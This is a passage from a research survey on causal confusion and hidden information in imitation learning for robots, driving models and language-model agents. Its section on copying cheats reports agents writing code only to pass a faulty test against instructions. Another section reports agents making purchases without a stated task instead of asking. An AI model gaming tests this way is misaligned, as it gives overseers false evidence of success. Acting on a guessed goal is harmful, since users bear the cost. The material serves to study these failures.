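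The same pattern had already appeared in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Dequan Wang, Devin and colleagues trained models to drive in the video game GTA V, with or without the car's recent positions as input. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the recorded actions.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
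| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The model with history predicted the recordings better than the one without it, but drove worse. Collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is more convincing. The table doesn't show which cue in the history the model used, but past positions reveal the car's speed and therefore much of what the driver had just been doing.

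A developer who chose the model with the lower error on held-out episodes would pick the worse driver, because those episodes come from the same demonstrator and so contain the same misleading correlations as the training episodes.

### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the previous action was the misleading cue in all the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, and calls this special case the copycat problem. In its example, a car waits at a red light and starts when the light turns green. A model that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver starts moving, so a car driven by that model would never leave the light.

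Suppose the recording contains 100 decisions, with one change from braking to accelerating. Copying the previous action is right 99 times. If the model reads the traffic light correctly only 97% of the time, following the light is right 97 times. Imitation training therefore favors copying, although only following the light gets the car moving.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can easily work out the previous action from its input. To test this, they trained imitators on six simulated robots, giving each imitator two consecutive observations that included joint positions but not speeds. They then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six robots, the network's error was lower for the imitator's actions than for the expert's, by a factor of about 3 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged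 runner, and more than 30 for Humanoid. One walking robot fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent the knee. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

The imitators with more predictable actions earned less reward. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because a robot that has failed for some other reason may also move predictably.

The remedy provides better evidence because it removes the suspected cue. An encoder network turns the observations into a summary $e_t$, and a second network uses $e_t$ to choose the action. A third network, the adversary, predicts the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$ and the correct current action $a_t$. Training adjusts the encoder to make this prediction less accurate. Because the adversary already has $a_t$, removing information that the two actions share would not hurt its prediction. The encoder therefore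 removes only the information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not already provide. The full method also penalises the total amount of information in $e_t$.

The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Robot | Imitator, one observation | Imitator, two observations | Two observations, full method | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
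| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The second observation helped on five of the six robots, so extra history doesn't always make an imitator worse. But the imitators did even better when they couldn't use it to copy. On Hopper, the adversary without the information penalty raised the error on held-out recordings about tenfold, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. The large remaining gap on Humanoid suggests that copying was not the main problem there.

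### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. They attribute them to *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model sees in training and those it meets in use. If a model driving a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that the car was just braking, so it brakes again. This feedback leads the model further and further from the situations in its training data.

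They mainly argue that nothing relevant is hidden in the tests of de Haan and colleagues. If the input $s_t$ contains everything that influenced the expert, then $P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$ and no confounding remains. With unlimited recordings of every kind of situation and a flexible enough model, plain imitation would learn the right rule. On this view, the failures come from too little data or an unsuitable model.

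The two papers partly disagree because they consider different variables. The brake light and braking share a common cause, but once we know whether a pedestrian is in the road, the light doesn't help us predict what the driver will do. An analyst can adjust for this confounder, as with a server log that records severity. In practice, the recordings contain few moments in which the two rules predict different actions, such as the instant when a pedestrian appears and the light is still off. A model that gets all such moments wrong loses very little accuracy.

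Spencer and colleagues use an established bound to show how small errors grow. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, the expected number of wrong steps over $T$ steps can reach about $T^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake can put the model in unfamiliar situations where it gets every later step wrong. If the expert also labels the situations the model reaches on its own, the number can stay near $T\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is 10 wrong steps and the second is 0.1.

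How bad the problem gets depends on the task. In the easy case, the model can represent the expert's rule exactly, and more data drives $\epsilon$ to zero. In the hard case, the model can't represent the rule exactly and reaches some situations the expert never visits, so it needs further help from the expert. Spencer and colleagues call the case in between "Goldilocks" because the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally. In this case, a developer with a simulator can find which situations the model reaches and give more weight to recordings of them.

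They also found that plain imitation did well on standard benchmarks. With 25 expert episodes, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and slightly outscored the expert on HalfCheetah. They then repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor imitation, and got "reasonable results" with stronger optimization and different model classes.

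On Hopper, plain imitation reached 92% of the expert's reward in the test by Spencer and colleagues, but only 16% in the test by Wen and colleagues, who hid the robot's speed. The experts and training methods also differed, but the comparison fits the view that missing information makes imitation much harder.

### What the two accounts predict

Both accounts predict that a model can have a low error on held-out episodes and still fail when it acts, and that more data can help. The covariate-shift account predicts improvement as the recordings cover more of the situations the model gets into. Under the causal account, the new recordings must also separate the true cause from the misleading cue, so a thousand more hours of steady braking would improve model A very little.

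The causal account predicts that removing a misleading input can improve performance while making held-out predictions worse, and Wen and colleagues found this. Covariate shift can also explain the result, because the misleading input, the previous action, is also the one that changes most when the model takes over.

A clearer test would change the cue without feedback from the model's actions. Suppose the brake light's bulb burns out. A model that relies on the light will brake less, even if all its earlier actions matched the driver's. This is still a covariate shift, but the model's errors did not cause it. The causal account explains why this shift does damage while a change in the dashboard's color might not.

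The accounts also agree about cases where the expert used information that the model doesn't receive. Spencer and colleagues accept that such an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. The section "When the demonstrator knew something the agent does not" covers these cases.

### The problem in recent robotics

Researchers are still looking for a general solution. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator, then trained the imitator's image network to respond most strongly to those regions. Their method improved on plain imitation by a margin 179% larger than the next best method's in the games and 76% larger in the driving test. The method relies on people looking mostly at what matters to their decisions, and logs of language-model agents contain no comparable record.

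In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review the dispute and conclude that, under either name, the problem is "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They note that each version has needed either its own remedy or the more burdensome one of asking the expert again, and that nobody has shown that a remedy specific to one version works on another.

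Their own case involves a robot whose main model stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over. If the main model proposed action $a_b$ and the operator took action $a_h$, the network should learn the correction $\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$. It might seem helpful to give the network $a_b$ as an input. But the network's error is then

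$$\Delta - \Delta^* = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h.$$

Since the correction network receives $a_b$ as input, its output $\Delta$ can cancel $a_b$, and $a_b + \Delta$ can be any function of the inputs. Guo and colleagues prove that training the correction is then equivalent to training a new imitator from scratch, regardless of the amount of data. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the main model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that did not receive $a_b$ raised this to 95.0%, while adding one that did lowered it to 40.0%.

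What they describe as causal confusion differs from the brake-light case because the proposed action is, by definition, part of the correction, so using it to predict the correction is not a mistake. The harm arises because a small network has to learn the whole skill from a few takeovers. With more takeovers and a larger network, plain imitation might do well, as Spencer and colleagues would expect.

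### Language-model agents without a task

The task description is one of the main reasons for each action in a language-model agent's episode. The history and the current observation matter too, but they often suggest a next step without showing what the user wants. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf will probably put the book there, even if the task was to put it on the desk.

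In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how often models act without a task description. They took 400 moments from the middle of episodes in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the history, observation and available actions unchanged. They prompted each model to think first and then either act or ask a clarifying question, and collected ten responses per moment. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each model acted.

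| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Models acted more often when the context suggested a specific next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in these cases, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, place or procedure. In ScienceWorld, it acted in 60.2% and 1.8% of responses, respectively. The difference was much smaller for some other models, such as Qwen3-8B in ScienceWorld (95.8% and 92.1%).

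Many responses noted that the task was missing but went ahead anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the missing requirements in 920 of the 960 cases where it acted in WebShop. A language-model judge found that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal was not stated, but assumed from a click on grey curtains in the history that the user wanted grey, and bought them.

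That assumption has some basis. The history came from an agent that knew the task, so its click on grey is evidence about the task. The "xxxx" test shows that models act on such evidence when they could ask for clarification instead, which is risky when the action is a purchase. It doesn't show that they have misunderstood why the agent took the recorded actions.

To measure how much failing to ask for clarification lowers success, Liu and colleagues also gave agents incomplete or contradictory task descriptions at the start of an episode and let them ask questions. The agents asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate was 84.0% with the full description and 52.0% with an incomplete or contradictory one.

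### What fine-tuning does to the task's influence

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models on episodes with complete task descriptions. At several points during training, they measured *attention*, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. Overall, attention to the task description fell and attention to the current observation rose.

Attention is an indirect measure, because the text after the task can carry information about the task. The researchers therefore also built 458 cases in which the history and observation stayed the same but a new task made the recorded action wrong. For example, the recorded action selects blue on a product page, and the new task asks for red. The table shows the percentage of all responses in which models still took the recorded action, before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps.

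| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Part of the rise could come from models learning to write valid commands, since an unreadable response never counts as a match. But in the same 20 combinations, the rate also rose between steps 20 and 800, after the models had had some practice with the format.

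This experiment provides the clearest evidence in this section of causal confusion in language-model agents. It changes something that prompted the recorded action and keeps what accompanied it. A model that relied on the task would change its action, but the fine-tuned models increasingly repeated the recorded one. However, most models repeated the wrong action in only a minority of responses.

Liu and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for the brake light. A model can predict a recorded purchase by checking the product against the task, or by continuing the usual sequence of selecting options and then buying. Either method lowers the training loss, which does not depend on what the model would have done with a different task.

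Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began each response by restating the task, but the rate of wrong repeated actions still rose during training. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in the drawer.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can have the same effect as imitation. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, the rate on WebShop rose from 10.0% to 34.8%.

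### A loss that compares two tasks

To counter this, Liu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that they call Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. For each training example, they swap the task for another one with similar wording and keep everything else, including the recorded response. Let $L_{\text{src}}$ be the average loss on the response with the original task, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ the average loss with the replacement. Their ratio is

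$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}} + 10^{-5}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the response is harder to predict when the task is wrong, as it should be. Let $\rho_0$ be the ratio for a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and $\rho_{\text{cur}}$ the current ratio. For a batch of $B$ examples, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\bigl(0,\ \log\rho_0^{(i)} - \log\rho_{\text{cur}}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

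where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss and $\lambda = 0.3$.

Suppose that, before training, the model's loss on the response is 1.0 with the right task and 1.2 with the wrong one. After some training, the losses have fallen to 0.20 and 0.21. The model now predicts the response much better, but the ratio of the two losses has dropped from 1.2 to 1.05, so the task makes less difference. The penalty for this example is $\log(1.2/1.05) \approx 0.13$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. If the ratio stays at 1.2 or higher, there is no penalty.

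The researchers tested the method on types of tasks absent from training, with three training runs per method. For Qwen3-8B, average success rose from 42.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 47.6% with TPNLL. Success rose from 54.9% to 59.4% in ALFWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3% in ScienceWorld, and from 47.3% to 51.0% in WebShop. The average also rose for Qwen3-14B (47.1% to 52.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (36.8% to 40.1%). Three simpler penalties based on the same pairs of tasks helped Qwen3-8B less and lowered the average for Qwen3-14B.

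The choice of replacement task matters. When the task was picked at random, success stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a response to one task is already very unlikely given an unrelated one, so the model learns little from the comparison.

TPNLL reduced the repetition of wrong actions but did not eliminate it. In the reinforcement-learning version, the rate on WebShop was 28.4% instead of 34.8%, still well above the 10.0% before training. The method also requires the developer to know which part of the input should matter, which is easy when that part is the task description but harder when it is a line in an error log.

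### Repeating the most frequent action

Agents can also copy actions without being mistaken about the reasons behind them. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with ten buttons that give different average rewards. The prompt listed earlier presses, which a program had chosen at random, and their rewards. The researchers repeated the last press in that history up to 100 more times.

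The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. It tended to choose the best button it had already tried and neglect the rest. In a separate game with ten buttons, it had tried only about 65% of them after 50 presses. A log from such an agent would lack overlap, because it would contain no results for the buttons the agent never tried.

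Schmied and colleagues compare this *frequency bias* to the copycat problem and suggest that it comes from pretraining, in which models learn to predict text. But the presses were random, so the model had no underlying reason to get wrong, and the result shows copying rather than causal confusion. After the small model was trained on rewards, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions.

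Imitation can also work well in this game. The small model learned from 32,000 recorded runs of a standard algorithm that balances trying new buttons against using good ones, and then performed about as well as the algorithm. The algorithm's choices depend only on past presses and rewards, all of which were available to the model.

### Copying a cheat that was rejected

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied copying among AI agents working in teams. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass all of them. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. A shared record showed code that teammates had submitted.

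When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. When Vaid changed only the cheat's label, from "accepted" to "rejected", fewer agents copied it, but most still did. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the decision. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats, 59 cheated.

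One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. Of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 cheated. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that the record shows agents a method they had not thought of, which would explain why they also copy rejected cheats.

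These experiments do not show causal confusion. The models' weights were fixed, so no imitation training took place. The agents copied a forbidden cheat, but they were right that it would pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbors without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

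Within a conversation, the effect could persist even when the record was empty. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on 70% of new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the habit carried over through the notes.

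## When the demonstrator knew something the agent does not

The driving model that braked for the dashboard light had the pedestrian in view but relied on the wrong cue. In other cases, the right cue is missing from the record. An engineer might roll back a server because a colleague phoned to say that the last update was faulty, while the log shows only an alert and a rollback. More episodes like this don't help an agent imitating the engineer, because none of them contains the phone call.

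The imitator has to act without a fact that the demonstrator had, so it usually performs somewhat worse. It can also draw false conclusions about that fact from its own actions.

### The prize-or-frog problem

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain these false conclusions using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens, and $o$ the result, $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so $P(\theta) = 1/2$.

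A model that learns from the expert's episodes, which record $a$ and $o$ but not $\theta$, predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so $P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1$ and the model correctly predicts a prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, by sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do. It doesn't know where the prize is, so this amounts to tossing a coin. Say it opens box 1. If it updates in the same way as before, it infers that the prize is in box 1:

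$$P(o = +1 \mid a = 1) = \sum_\theta P(o = +1 \mid \theta, a = 1)\,P(\theta \mid a = 1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1.$$

If the coin had landed the other way, the model would have been equally certain about box 2. The model takes its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call a *self-delusion*.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The coin toss did not depend on $\theta$, so $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = 1/2$, and

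$$P(o = +1 \mid do(a = 1)) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The general formulas for the probability of $\theta$ after an action and its result are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that each product must be divided by the sum of the products for the two boxes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The intervention removes $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would take action $a$ if $\theta$ were true. That term is evidence about $\theta$ only if whoever chose the action knew $\theta$. Both formulas keep the term for the result, because finding a frog in box 1 shows where the prize is. If the model finds a frog, the first formula divides zero by zero, because the model had assigned that result a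 probability of zero.

### Losing and growing more confident

A self-delusion can grow over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

When the expert pulls an arm, the odds that it is the best arm rather than any given other arm rise by a factor of $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A loss divides those odds by $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A model that treats its own pulls as the expert's therefore doubles the odds in favor of an arm each time it pulls that arm and loses. If it treats its pulls as interventions, each losing pull divides the odds by 3.

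The paper shows three 20-round runs of each version, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run, the model that counted its own pulls as evidence pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only 5 times. In another run it settled on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried several arms in all three runs and then mostly pulled arm 1.

The server log shows how much an imitator loses from missing information and from self-delusion. The agent that wrote the log could see severity and fixed 73.3% of incidents, while an imitator that copies its action frequencies without seeing severity fixes 66.5%. This whole loss comes from not knowing the severity, since the imitator has not yet drawn any false conclusion.

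Suppose the imitator's restart fails and it gets a second attempt, and that the original agent chose its second attempts by severity, with the same frequencies as its first. Restarts fail in 80% of severe incidents and 10% of mild ones, so the chance that this incident is mild is $10/(10 + 80)$, or 11%. But the original agent restarted nine times as often in mild incidents, so an imitator that treats its own blind restart as the original agent's choice puts the chance at 53%. It then restarts again 52% of the time, instead of the 19% that the correct calculation gives. If second attempts work as often as first ones, it fixes 45% of these incidents instead of 57%. After a failed rollback, the mistake hardly matters, because the imitator mostly rolls back again either way.

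### When the delusion is small

Self-delusion requires hidden context. If the model can see $\theta$, its own action can't change the probability it assigns to $\theta$, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that observations are often rich enough to identify the task, which makes the effect negligible. For example, an imitator that can read an incident's severity from the alert doesn't infer it from its own restart.

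According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), the size of the delusion depends on where the evidence about the hidden fact comes from. If the consequences of actions reveal the fact quickly, they outweigh the false evidence. The delusion is large when the expert acts decisively and the consequences are noisy, or when the fact always influences the expert but only sometimes affects what happens.

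Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to observational confounding, the problem with the success rates in the server log. The arithmetic is similar, since both mistakes come from using $P(o \mid a)$ where $P(o \mid do(a))$ is needed. But someone who misreads the log is wrong about what restarting achieves, while the model in the prize-or-frog problem can know exactly what opening each box would yield for each location of the prize. The model is wrong about where the prize is, and only after it acts.

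### Which demonstrators an imitator can match

An imitator that avoids self-delusion still lacks the demonstrator's information. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when this matters. They call a demonstrator's performance *imitable* if, in every model that fits the causal graph, the recorded data determine a rule that uses only what the imitator sees and gives the same distribution of outcomes as the demonstrator.

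To test whether an imitator can match the demonstrator, one deletes the arrows that leave the action $X$ in the causal diagram and looks for a set $Z$ of variables that blocks every remaining path between $X$ and the outcome $Y$. The imitator must be able to see everything in $Z$ before it acts. If such a set exists, the imitator matches the demonstrator by copying the recorded frequencies $P(x \mid z)$. Otherwise, no rule is guaranteed to match the demonstrator.

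Their example uses drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the speeds and positions of the cars ($Z$) but not the tail light of the car in front ($L$). The driver behind reacts to that light.

- The test fails if the light also bears on how good the driver's choice is, because nothing the imitator sees blocks the path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$. In a version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while an imitator that copies $P(x \mid z)$ perfectly averages 0.5.
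- The test passes if the light affects the driver but has no direct effect on the outcome. The remaining path through the light is $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, which $Z$ blocks. The imitator then varies its speed for no visible reason, as the driver seemed to, but this does no harm.

The test resembles the back-door criterion but also requires the agent to have the information in time to act on it. If a reviewer labels each incident's severity a week later, an analyst can use the labels to correct the recorded success rates, but an imitator can't use them during the incident. Zhang and colleagues also give a graph in which the front-door method can estimate the action's effect even though no imitator can match the demonstrator.

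An agent can do at least as well as the demonstrator even when the test fails. In the server example, the test fails because severity is a hidden common cause of action and outcome. Yet always rolling back, regardless of severity, would fix 78% of incidents, compared with the original agent's 73.3%. An imitator won't find this rule, because imitation training is based only on which actions the original agent took.

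Imitation can also be possible in some situations but not others. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, describe a driver who follows a speed limit that the recordings omit. An imitator learns an average speed, which may be too fast for winding roads and too slow for highways. In heavy traffic, however, the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so the imitator can match it. An agent that handles incidents could imitate engineers where every engineer would do the same thing, and ask for help elsewhere. It would need to know which situations those are, and Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding imitability with such context-specific information is computationally hard in general (NP-hard). Without that information, a single path-blocking test is enough to decide.

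### Several actions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to episodes with several actions. Its opening example is a driver who hears car horns and a self-driving car that has no microphone. If the car has cameras facing forwards, backwards and sideways, it can observe everything that determines whether someone honks and can match the driver. Without the side cameras, its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

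Over several steps, an imitator can respond to everything it sees as the demonstrator would and still fail. In another of their examples, a demonstrator sees a coin toss hidden from the imitator, and the demonstrator's first action repeats the result. An observation then shows whether this toss differs from a second hidden toss, and the demonstrator's second action repeats the observation. The attempt succeeds if the two actions together encode the second toss, as the demonstrator's always do. The imitator can copy the second action perfectly because it gets the same observation, but it has to guess the first, so it succeeds only half the time.

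This example satisfies an older version of the back-door criterion for sequences of actions. That version checks the first action as if the second were fixed in advance, although the imitator's second action will depend on the observation. Kumor and colleagues start from the last action and work backwards, checking each action in a graph where all later ones already follow the imitator's rules. They prove that the imitator can match the demonstrator if and only if the graph passes this test.

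The new test also allows for recovery. An agent may be unable to imitate an early action, but this does no harm if later actions make the early one irrelevant to the outcome.

### Working out the missing fact

Over a long episode, an agent may be able to infer what the demonstrator knew. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down because the forecast warns of ice that a camera can't see. A self-driving car without the forecast could learn about the ice from how its wheels grip the road. But if it also treats its own speed as evidence, it might conclude from driving fast that there is no ice.

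Their method trains the agent to infer the hidden fact only from the consequences of its actions:

1. The agent explores the environment without knowing the hidden fact. An inference network learns to summarise each episode so far in a way that helps to predict what happens next. The explorer's actions carry no extra information about the fact, so the network can learn about it only from how the environment responds.
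2. The network estimates the hidden fact for each of the expert's recorded episodes, and the agent learns to imitate the expert's actions given these estimates.
3. In use, the agent alternates between acting and updating its estimate.

They tested this on the slot machine and three simulated control tasks. In the control tasks, the expert knew which controls of a lunar lander were swapped, what speed a running robot should reach, or where a four-legged robot should go. An ordinary imitator with a memory of the episode did much worse than one trained with the hidden fact. On two of the control tasks, the new method matched DAgger, an algorithm that asks the expert what to do in situations the imitator reaches, and it came close on the third. The researchers deliberately made the problem severe by adding randomness to the environments, so that the expert's actions revealed more than their consequences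 did.

The agent needs an environment to practise in, and the hidden fact has to stay the same throughout an episode. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough in principle, but only with infinitely many, infinitely long episodes in which the expert repeatedly tries every action in every state. An engineer who knows what is wrong with a server rarely tries all the other remedies.

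Ortega and colleagues also propose training with an expert who can be consulted during the episode. The model chooses an action, and the expert reveals what it would have done instead. The model learns from the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's own choice. Recordings can't replace the expert, because a recorded episode doesn't show what would have followed a different action, and another episode that starts with the model's action may come from a situation with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

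### Causes that nobody saw

Some hidden influences on a recorded action are unknown to the demonstrator too. For example, a deployment tool might silently turn rollbacks into restarts when the network is congested, and the congestion might also slow the website. Restarts would then be correlated with a slow website in the log, even though the engineer ordered rollbacks.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate these influences from the demonstrator's private knowledge. In their example, airline experts set profit margins using seasonal patterns and events that are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know at the time, also change the ticket prices. An imitator should try to infer the seasonal patterns, but it shouldn't copy the effect of the costs.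 They write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's rule, $s_t$ the visible state, $u^o_t$ what only the expert sees, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ noise that nobody sees. Ordinary imitation from the history $h_t$ also learns the average of $u^\varepsilon_t$ given $h_t$. That average is not zero, because the noise has affected the states in the history as well as the action.

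To remove it, they use an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. This is a variable that helps to predict the input, is independent of the hidden noise, and affects the action only through the input. If the noise lasts fewer than $k$ steps, the history up to step $t - k$ meets these conditions. The imitator's rule $\pi_h$ should then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

The rule has to be right on average for each older history, and the current noise cancels out of that average. The algorithm first learns to generate the last $k$ steps from the older history, then fits the rule to these generated steps.

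In a simulation of ticket pricing, ordinary imitation earned about as much as random actions, with or without the history. An instrument-based method that ignored the experts' private knowledge did better, and the new method did best. Its advantage over the other instrument-based method nearly vanished when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old contains little information about the current season.

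The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that someone knows roughly how long it lasts. These assumptions fit prices and motor forces better than an agent's commands, because there is no obvious way to add noise to "restart the server". For language-model agents, the distinction between the two kinds of hidden cause is therefore probably more useful than the algorithm.

### Language-model agents with better-informed teachers

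A language-model agent's prompt contains tool results and user messages, which are observations, and its own earlier reasoning and commands, which are actions. Imitation training treats both simply as text. Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model should treat the words it generated itself as interventions. For example, an agent might write that an outage is a passing overload because engineers in its training episodes often wrote this after a phone call. It could then treat that sentence as a finding. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers later train on such episodes, the new training will confirm the delusion.

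There seems to be little direct evidence on how often people's recorded episodes relied on unrecorded facts, or on what agents lose by learning from them. The closest experiments use *on-policy self-distillation*. A student model attempts a task, and a copy of it acts as the teacher, with privileged information such as a worked solution. At each point in the attempt, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. This resembles training with an available expert, because the teacher responds to the student's own actions. It should therefore reduce self-delusion, but it doesn't give the student the missing information.

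*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on household tasks (ALFWorld), app-based tasks (AppWorld) and retail customer service (τ²-retail). The teacher saw either successful episodes from stronger models or hints based on those episodes. Training often helped, and full episodes usually worked better than short hints. But a model that reasons at length before answering sometimes did worse with more information. In retail, adding the stronger model's observations or reasoning to the recorded actions caused large declines in performance.

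A hint that helped the teacher did not always help the student. The correlation between how much a hint helped each of them ranged from −0.56 to 0.96, depending on the student and benchmark. On ALFWorld, a teacher with a reference episode could copy the episode's last action without taking the steps that led to it. In retail, the teacher could give the answer without making the required changes to the database.

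In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained some students with a teacher that saw worked solutions to mathematics problems and others with one that saw only the problems. The table shows the teacher's accuracy on hard problems and how much better students did on competition problems when their teacher had not seen the solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Teacher without solution | Teacher with solution | Students' advantage without it |
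| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 40.5% | 1.4 points |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 64.2% | 15.2 points |
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 58.6% | 8.6 points |

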